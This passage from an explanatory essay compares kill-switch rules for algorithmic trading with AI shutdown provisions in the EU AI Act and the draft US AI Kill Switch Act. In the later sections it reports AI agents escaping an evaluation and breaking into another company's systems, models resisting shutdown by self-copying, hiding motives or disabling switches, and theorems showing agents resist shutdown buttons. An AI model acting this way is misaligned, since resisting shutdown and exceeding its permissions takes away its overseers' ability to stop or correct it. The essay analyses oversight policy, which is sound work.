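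| Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event | Alert |
| Act on an alert as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way | Action that depends on a person |

The limit on repeated executions is a complete, binding halt, like the counter that Knight disconnected from Power Peg. The kill functionality is only an ability, and its article does not set a trigger or specify when the firm should use it. CQG responded to the kill functionality requirement by building its Emergency Controls page, which requires a user to confirm.

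The article also does not describe a particular device. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, addresses whether a firm needs a single button for all its orders in all asset classes. ESMA replied that the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all orders at any or all venues.

The regulation requires a firm to set limits on a strategy's positions before it deploys an algorithm. For derivatives, the firm must also control the maximum positions once trading has begun. Clearing firms must set position limits for their clients. But no article requires a halt to close a position the firm already holds. The business continuity rules require only that the firm have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions, so the firm decides whether to hold, hedge or sell. A firm that has built only what the kill-functionality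 article describes still has to make that choice.

The five-second deadline applies to the fastest part of the chain, and the regulation sets no such deadline for the human response. At its average pace, Knight would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds, and far more while people worked out what to do. Citigroup's alerts came almost as quickly but stopped nothing. The regulation does require that someone independent of the trader also monitor trading, and that the firm periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

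The regulation allows a firm to override its own controls and submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. By that standard, a pop-up that the trader can dismiss without anyone else's approval hardly counts as a block.

Firms must also produce more proof than firms in the United States. Every year, the risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. It must also test whether its controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

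This stress test is useful, but it misses many faults. It must not affect the live trading systems, so it can't reveal that the kill switch has an expired password for the real account. It also tests only heavy load, and a runaway program can send far more than twice the usual volume. The regulation doesn't require a firm to test a halt by cutting its broker connection partway through, or to rehearse the whole halt with a real account.

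### What supervisors have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. The regulator read their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's gateway.

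The weaknesses were mostly in who was responsible for the controls and how well staff understood them. Some firms had not clearly recorded who owned a control, some compliance staff had a weak grasp of how the controls worked, and some self-assessments left out parts of the regulation entirely. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator asked two firms for attestations (formal statements) to make sure that improvements followed.

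The FCA's published findings are encouraging about blocking new orders, but they don't mention kill functionality, so they provide no evidence about cancelling orders already at an exchange. The FCA also doesn't report triggering any control to test it, so its conclusions rest largely on the firms' written and spoken accounts.

National supervisors in the EU had come to apply the same regulation differently, so ESMA (2026) published a briefing that February to align them on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. It also touches on AI. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. The Citigroup case supports giving hard blocks priority. The briefing isn't binding, but CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors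 expect.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. South Korea's law, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown only when an agency requests one.

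Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify the action that leads to it. The trading regulation also requires an ability, kill functionality, and specifies the action, which is cancelling orders, but it doesn't specify the state in which the account ends up.

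A trading firm that cancels every order, including its stop-loss, has used its kill functionality as defined. A requirement to halt in a safe state could prevent that mistake, but only if someone has already decided that the safe state includes a stop-loss.

The AI Act also requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to suspend it when the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need, or how operation resumes.

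The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed their start to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The American bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover much more of the chain. Supporters quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argue that no current law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the incident probably drew attention to a bill that was already largely written.

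In that draft, the duties would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules.

| Link in the chain | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage |
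| Decision | The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Command | An order to the company, which remains in effect during an appeal |
| Protective action | A proportionate response, which may include stopping the model from running, cutting off users or shutting the system down |
| Confirmation | A report from the company, which the department must verify by audit, inspection or similar means |
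| Latch | No conditions for restarting |

The draft's confirmation requirement is stronger than anything in the trading rules because someone outside the company must check that the stop took effect. But that check happens only after an emergency order. Until then, the company must maintain the ability to shut its system down but doesn't have to demonstrate it, so a broken switch could go unnoticed for years.

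An exception for minor failings makes this worse, because a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That period is reasonable for a late form, but for a kill switch it could mean a month without protection, on top of however long the defect went unnoticed.

The draft also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation when they escaped onto the open internet, so a company in the same position could argue that the law didn't apply. The government could reply that an attack on another company's computers is no longer a test. The final law should settle this, since the question concerns the incident that made the bill well known.

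The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred, and consultation involving three departments will usually make the process slow. The company also has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The emergency power therefore suits dangers that last for days. A faster danger would be over before the order arrived, so the company would need its own trigger to halt the system in time, and the draft doesn't require one.

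Under the draft, a company that ignores an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If the company earns $500 million a year from the system, each day's fine would equal about 15 days' revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it would lose more revenue by shutting down than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order may be the more serious threat for the largest companies.

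Other bills were at a similarly early stage in the autumn. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on September 16, and Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September 15, would have the government's standards institute develop standards and guidance for controlling AI agents. Semafor reported that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, though its text was not yet public. In early October, Perez wrote that Congress had still not enacted a federal law on stopping AI systems.

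### A law can't supply the brakes

Perez argues that engineering limits what a law on stopping can achieve. A law can't change the physics that determines how long a train takes to stop. It can impose a speed limit or require more space between trains, so that the existing brakes are good enough. It can also require railroads to install better brakes, as Congress did in 1893, but engineers have to know how to build them.

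A law ordering developers to build AI agents that reliably accept being shut down might demand something nobody yet knows how to make. Perez cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button or get them to press it. Benavoli and colleagues have proved that an ordinary scale of rewards can't express an absolute ban on disobeying a shutdown command, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing the task. Perez concludes that the law should require permissions, gates and other external controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, rather than obedient models. Munirathinam's experiments support this, since the interceptor stopped every run while most models ignored the request to stop.

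A legally ordered halt can affect more people than the order covers if the available switch cannot separate them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it complied by withdrawing both models from everyone, including American users. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing the safeguards that had prompted the order.

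This argument is stronger against laws that demand a result during an emergency than against laws that require the equipment to be in place beforehand. The EU's trading regulation, for example, requires firms to trace each order to an algorithm, which makes a selective halt possible. Perez's own proposals are of the second kind, and include a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone could halt it, and a public emergency power over the computing infrastructure it runs on.

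### Dependent services and copies elsewhere

A mandatory shutdown could disrupt services that rely on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that business processes could fail overnight, and that using a switch too aggressively could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. The June order partly supports this objection, because customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a danger that Anthropic disputed.

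The draft AI Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. But it does not require those steps, and the company must notify users only "to the extent practicable". Customers therefore need their own fallback. A firm whose trading agent loses its model should treat the loss like a missing heartbeat signal.

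Copies of a model are harder to shut down. AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centers, and Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that someone would have to find all of it first. In an interview with IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared a universal switch to turning off the whole internet. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models may resist by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and have already been caught trying all three.

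These are good reasons to doubt a universal switch, but the draft requires only that a large company be able to stop its own system. Doing so would cut off everyone who reaches the model through that company's servers, but it would not stop a copy that someone had downloaded or stolen and was running elsewhere. Only whoever controls the computers running that copy could stop it, which is the best argument for Perez's power over infrastructure. A broker's kill switch has the same limitation, since it can't stop orders at another broker, but it is still worth having.

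Organizations that use agents can act without waiting for a law, though most have not. ITPro reports that in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Rebholz advises companies to control their own agents and defend against everyone else's. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, which also offer some protection against an escaped copy of an agent. Once they expire, a broker that checks credentials on every order can refuse the copy's orders wherever it is running.
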